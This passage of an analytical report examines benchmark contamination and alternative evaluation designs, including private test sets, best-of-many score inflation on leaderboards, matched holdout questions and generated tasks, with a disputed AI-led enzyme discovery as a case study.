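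This is a good reason not to treat a list of solved problems as a measure of how much a model contributes to mathematics. But it doesn't weaken the narrower conclusion that the model produced a correct answer nobody had written down, which is what matters to someone worried about memorization.

### An enzyme that was not in print

Outside mathematics, it is harder to be sure that nobody has the answer. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. In early October, its function was still unknown.

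Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

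Anthropic answered in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) that it does not train Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them. If so, the Copenhagen conversations can't have reached the agents through the weights or through a colleague who had seen them. But Anthropic's general description of its training data allows for data from users who sent feedback or gave permission, so it would help to know whether anyone on the Copenhagen team did either.

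The two accounts are compatible. Anthropic's denial covers the transcripts, whereas Mestre's suspicion is about the people who set up the search. A researcher who hears at a conference that a certain family of enzymes looks promising can point 950 agents at it without telling them the answer. It is also possible that nobody passed anything on, and both groups may have found the same system independently in DNA databases that anyone can search.

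An outsider could better judge between Anthropic's account and Mestre's with every instruction the agents received and a dated record of what the Copenhagen team knew. A search that began with a broad request for unfamiliar enzymes would support Anthropic's account, while one that began close to the right family would support Mestre's. Evaluators planning such a test can keep those records from the start and ask specialists beforehand whether anyone is already working on the problem.

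## Private, rewritten and generated tasks

Live tests can take months to produce a score, and few subjects have a steady supply of unsolved problems whose answers are easy to check. An evaluator who needs a score on release day can instead keep the questions secret, rewrite old ones or have a program generate new ones. These designs don't depend on a published cutoff, but they do depend on how well the evaluator has hidden the questions, or on how far the rewritten or generated questions differ from the model's training data.

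### Who sees a private question

ARC-AGI is a series of reasoning benchmarks. In its first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks each for ARC-AGI-2. The organizers send the semi-private set to commercial models and accept some risk of leakage. They keep the fully private set for competition entries, which run on it without internet access.

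A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, so an evaluator can't test it without sending the questions there. The developer doesn't receive the official answers, but could pay experts to write them. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) treats a test as leaked as soon as anyone sends it to a model over a network. Many developers offer settings that prevent logging, but evaluators have to trust the developer to honor them and their own colleagues to use them every time. The rule is a sensible precaution for important tests, though it can count a test as leaked when nobody has trained on it.

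The most secure test set can't be used on the strongest models, because their developers don't share the weights. In the 2025 ARC competition, the best entry scored 24% on the private tasks. A system built on Google's hosted Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2, at about 150 times the cost per task, but the organizers could verify that score only by sending tasks to Google.

A private set doesn't expire when a training cutoff moves, but frequent releases expose it more often. A developer that releases four hosted models a year receives the questions at least four times. Only the first model tested is certain to be uncontaminated, because its weights were fixed before the questions arrived. Replacing the set also gets more expensive as models improve. Esposito and Zhang point out that many people can write easy questions, but hard ones need authors near the limits of human ability in their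 subject.

Some evaluators publish part of a test, keep the rest private, and compare scores on the two parts. This is a weak check for leaks unless both parts are large and equally hard. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 private ones. Models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions. The paper rightly says that this comparison doesn't test for contamination.

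*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion from a similar comparison. Its system scored 76.1% on the public tasks used to tune it and 72.9% on the semi-private tasks, which the paper interprets as a sign of limited overfitting. With 120 tasks in each set, the 95% interval for this 3.2-point gap runs from about −8 to 14 points.

### Picking the best of many versions

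A developer can gain from a private set without seeing any of the questions. Suppose it has 27 versions of a model, each of which would solve 70% of an endless supply of similar tasks. An evaluator scores all 27 on the same 100 hidden tasks, and the developer publishes only the best score. That score will exceed 70% by an average of about

*inflation* = σ × √(1 − ρ) × *m*

Here σ is the standard error of one score, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points, and ρ is the correlation between the versions' scores. The constant *m*, about 2.0, is the expected maximum of 27 independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

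| Correlation between versions | Expected best score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 79% |
| 0.56 | 76% |
| 0.90 | 73% |

No version is better than any other, so the extra points are all luck. A larger test reduces the inflation, and with 1,000 tasks the figure in the middle row falls to 72%. Trying ten times as many versions raises the inflation by only about 40%.

The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Arena is a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, so it has no fixed hidden test set, but picking the best score works the same way. Singh and colleagues, many of whom work for the competing developer Cohere, also submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

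How much this matters depends on how similar the versions are. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also checked 394 claims that one model was better than the next on a public leaderboard. Only three were statistically significant even before correction, so sampling error is the bigger problem for most neighboring models.

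### Tuning to the score

Repeated feedback can reveal a hidden test's answers as well as which version of a model scored well by luck. Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions and a website reports exact scores. A competitor can change one answer, resubmit and see whether the score rises or falls, which reveals the right answer. After about 100 submissions, they have the whole answer key. Real tuning is usually less deliberate, but *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites work by Blum and Hardt showing that repeated feedback can lead developers to overfit to a test they have never seen.

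The first ARC-AGI benchmark was vulnerable because its organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). They now use one hidden set for the running leaderboard and another for the final result. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, also hides final scores until a contest closes.

Overfitting to a leaderboard has often been milder than these numbers suggest. Sculley and colleagues were surprised by an analysis of Kaggle contests in which the running leaderboard predicted the final order remarkably well. But *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes an exception from one competitor's records. The entry that scored highest on the final data, at 0.860, scored only 0.844 on the running leaderboard and would have been discarded if chosen by running score.

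*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports larger changes. Three entries with high public scores lost 9, 18 and 26 points in the hidden evaluation, while another rose from 45.45 to 63.64. The paper attributes this to tuning to the public score. But 45.45 and 63.64 are 5/11 and 7/11 as percentages, which suggests that the test had very few tasks and that chance explains part of the change in scores.

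### Competitions that score once

Sculley and colleagues argue that competitions are the best available standard for testing AI. They say that a test should use tasks that are new to every model and that no published test stays new, so a fair comparison must give all the models the same new tasks at the same time. Competitions already do this. Teams submit their systems by a deadline, and the platform runs them on isolated computers. In ARC's case, the platform calculates the final score once, after entries close. Sculley and colleagues all did this work at Kaggle, which Google owns, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

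The AI Mathematical Olympiad had mathematicians write new problems for its entrants. The Konwinski Prize froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on software issues people had reported in the meantime. It was therefore also a live test, like the forecasting tournaments.

Keeping test data secret doesn't prevent every leak. In one Kaggle contest, entrants had to find artificial signals in radio-telescope recordings, and the files' timestamps revealed which recordings contained one. Sculley and colleagues describe several such mistakes by careful organizers and argue that thousands of competitors are likely to find them quickly. That is probably true when entrants share what they find, as many on Kaggle do.

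A more serious objection is that the result measures a team's whole system. The winning ARC entry in 2025 relied heavily on synthetic training data and on further training during the test itself, so its 24% score is little evidence of how good the underlying model is. The contest also ran for more than seven months, and some models are replaced sooner than that. The next year's models can't be given the same test under the same conditions. Sculley and colleagues accept this because they value preventing leaks more than being able to repeat a result.

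They also answer the complaint that a deadline excludes good late entries. When they combined the submissions to past contests, the result was hardly better than the top entry, so they think competitors had already found nearly everything useful in the data. This finding doesn't apply to models that did not exist at the deadline. Competitions are an excellent way to compare systems that people can submit as files, but they are little help to a company choosing between hosted models this month.

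### New questions matched to an old test

A retrospective holdout is a set of new questions written to match an old public test. A model that has trained on neither set should score about the same on both, so a higher score on the public questions suggests that publishing them has inflated the score.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, built the best-known example. They worked with TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, and recommend basing each new question on a randomly drawn original. They used no language models to write the questions, which was slow but kept a model's style out of them. They then checked the match in four ways:

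- **Difficulty.** Three models whose training data ended before TruthfulQA came out took both tests, and their scores differed by 1.2 to 3.3 points.
- **Automatic sorting.** A small language model trained to tell the two sets apart was right 53.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.
- **Human sorting.** People shown two old questions and a new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, where guessing gives 33.3%.
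- **Meaning.** A program converted each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared how similar the questions within each set were.

None of the checks found a significant difference, but that doesn't prove the sets are equally hard. The margins of error on the difficulty comparison were as large as 8 points. The three models were also weak, so the check could miss a difference that affects only strong ones.

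Haimes and colleagues tested 20 models and found scores inflated by up to 16 points, with GPT-4's inflated by 11.1. They conclude that developers are gaming the test. The gap is good evidence that publishing the test raised the scores, but it doesn't show that developers did this deliberately, because accidentally copying the test into training data would also raise them.

The set quickly became outdated because Haimes and colleagues published the new questions. It is reliable only for models with training cutoffs before January 2024, and no current model has a cutoff that early. Another comparison would require another matched set. Checking that its difficulty matches the original's would require models that are still available and whose training data ends before the original test came out.

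### Why a rewritten question may still draw on memory

Later experiments showed that training on some of a test's questions can also help a model answer new ones written to match. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the half the model had not seen. Even a comparison with a perfectly matched holdout would therefore have shown almost no inflation. Accuracy did not improve on a separate set of detective stories, but it was close to chance there, so this is only weak evidence that the model had learned nothing more general.

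By contrast, training on exact copies of half of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and by only 2.4 on the other, so a holdout would have revealed most of the inflation.

In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) compared leaked questions, reworded versions of them, and other questions from the same benchmark. They fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on ordinary data and another on a mixture that included each leaked question three times.

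| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy without leak | Accuracy with leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA | Leaked | 28.7% | 97.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Reworded | 24.9% | 97.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Others | 26.9% | 86.1% |
| MMLU | Leaked | 45.1% | 89.2% |
| MMLU | Reworded | 43.4% | 87.5% |
| MMLU | Others | 40.6% | 47.5% |

Rewording hardly reduced the inflation on either benchmark, since a paraphrased question still has the same answer. The earlier o4-mini rewrites of coding problems, which removed a drop in scores, had changed the story, names and test values as well as the wording.

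A holdout resembles the "others" rows, so it would reveal about 37 of the 44 points of inflation on MMLU but only about 10 of 69 on TruthfulQA. The leak in this experiment was deliberately heavy, but the TruthfulQA result still suggests that Haimes and colleagues may have underestimated the inflation in models that trained on much of that test.

A retrospective holdout can still show that a model has memorized particular questions. But if the model scores about as well on the holdout as on the original test, it may have learned the test's style. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* recommends also reporting results on a related benchmark where the model scores well above chance. If only the score on the target benchmark rises, the improvement is probably narrow.

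Having a language model rewrite the questions saves most of the labor, but the results need checking. Chen and colleagues cite one automatically written reading test in which human reviewers found problems with about 10% of the items. That rate is high when the gap being measured is only a few points.

### Templates, games and invented facts

A template turns one problem into many by leaving blanks for a program to fill:

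*[Name] packs* a *boxes with* b *[fruit] each, then gives away* c *[fruit]. How many are left?*

The answer is always *ab* − *c*, so for *a* = 12, *b* = 30 and *c* = 4 it is 356. If *a* runs from 5 to 20, *b* from 10 to 50 and *c* from 1 to 49, there are 16 × 41 × 49 = 32,144 combinations of numbers. Choosing among 20 names and 10 kinds of fruit raises the total to about 6.4 million versions.

An evaluator can therefore make a fresh test for every model on its release day, at almost no cost. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring the collision rate, the share of items that two generated tests have in common. Two tests of 1,000 versions each would share fewer than one version on average. But a low collision rate doesn't show that the test is new to a model, because all 6.4 million versions need the same multiplication and subtraction.

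Other generators vary the structure of a problem as well as its numbers. Chen and colleagues describe DyVal, which generates a random network of linked calculations, describes it in words and asks for the final value. Evaluators have good control over difficulty because they can add steps, but few people ever need to solve such problems.

Simulated environments test a wider range of skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) replaces the grid puzzles with small games in which the model has to explore and work out the goal. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the 25 public games, but warns that its newest models may have been trained on those games. The organizers made the private games harder and gave them different mechanics. This protects the private score, but a gap between the public and private scores no longer reveals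 a leak, because the difference in difficulty could also explain it.

An evaluator can also invent facts, since a newly made-up answer is not in any training data. *FutureBench* (2026) asks about real events and supplies passages that support the true answer, support a planted false one, or contain too little information to decide. It first asks each question without a passage to check what the model can answer from memory. The test measures how a model handles evidence that may conflict with its memory, so questions stay useful even when a newer model's training data covers the events. For that model, the same false passage now contradicts something it learned in training. *FutureBench* recommends keeping the old questions fixed and reporting results on new ones separately.

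### Learning the generator

If the template is public, a developer can train on thousands of its versions, and the model may learn the formula instead of reading the problem. Changing a few words in the problem would show whether this has happened. If the packer gives away 4 pieces of fruit *from each box*, the answer is 12 × (30 − 4) = 312, but a model that has learned only the formula would still calculate 12 × 30 − 4 = 356.

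How far such training carries over to other tasks depends on what the model practiced. *REASONING GYM* (2025), which presents a large collection of task generators, found that training on its algorithmic tasks improved results in algebra by 29.1% and in geometry by 22.3%, although the model had not trained on either. All these tasks come from the same collection, so a shared answer format may explain part of the improvement. In *PuzzleCraft* (2025), by contrast, training on one kind of visual puzzle improved results on that kind but not on the others.

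*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) suggests that training on generated tasks helps with only some kinds of new tasks. A small model was trained on 6,000 generated programming tasks from six families, such as simulating moving boxes or gravity. On new combinations of these families, it went from solving almost nothing to solving 60% to 70%, but it still struggled with tasks that needed a different kind of solution. *Gym-V* (2026) found that training on broad groups of visual tasks helped with other groups, while training on geometry made some results worse. Training on one multi-turn game usually did little for other games.

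This evidence suggests that models learn more than the generator, since what they learn often carries over to similar tasks, though much less often to different ones. A high score on new versions of a public template is therefore good evidence of skill at that kind of problem, but poor evidence of general reasoning. Evaluators can get better evidence by keeping whole families of tasks private, because new random numbers alone don't change how a problem is solved.

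A generator can still produce new numbers when models are retrained frequently, but each new model may have had more practice on the generator's public tasks. The evaluator then needs someone to design a new generator.

| | Private sets | Rewritten tasks | Generated tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Delay** | None once the set exists; months for a competition | Long for a carefully matched set, short for automatic rewrites | Almost none once the generator exists |
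| **Cost** | High, especially for hard questions and replacements | High for human-written sets, low for automatic rewrites that need checking | High for a good generator, then almost nothing per item |
| **Exposure** | Developers of hosted models receive the questions, and repeated scores allow tuning | The original is public, and training on it can help with the new version | New items are unseen, but developers can train on a public generator |
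| **Realism** | High if the questions come from real work | The same as the original test | Usually low for templates, higher for detailed simulations |
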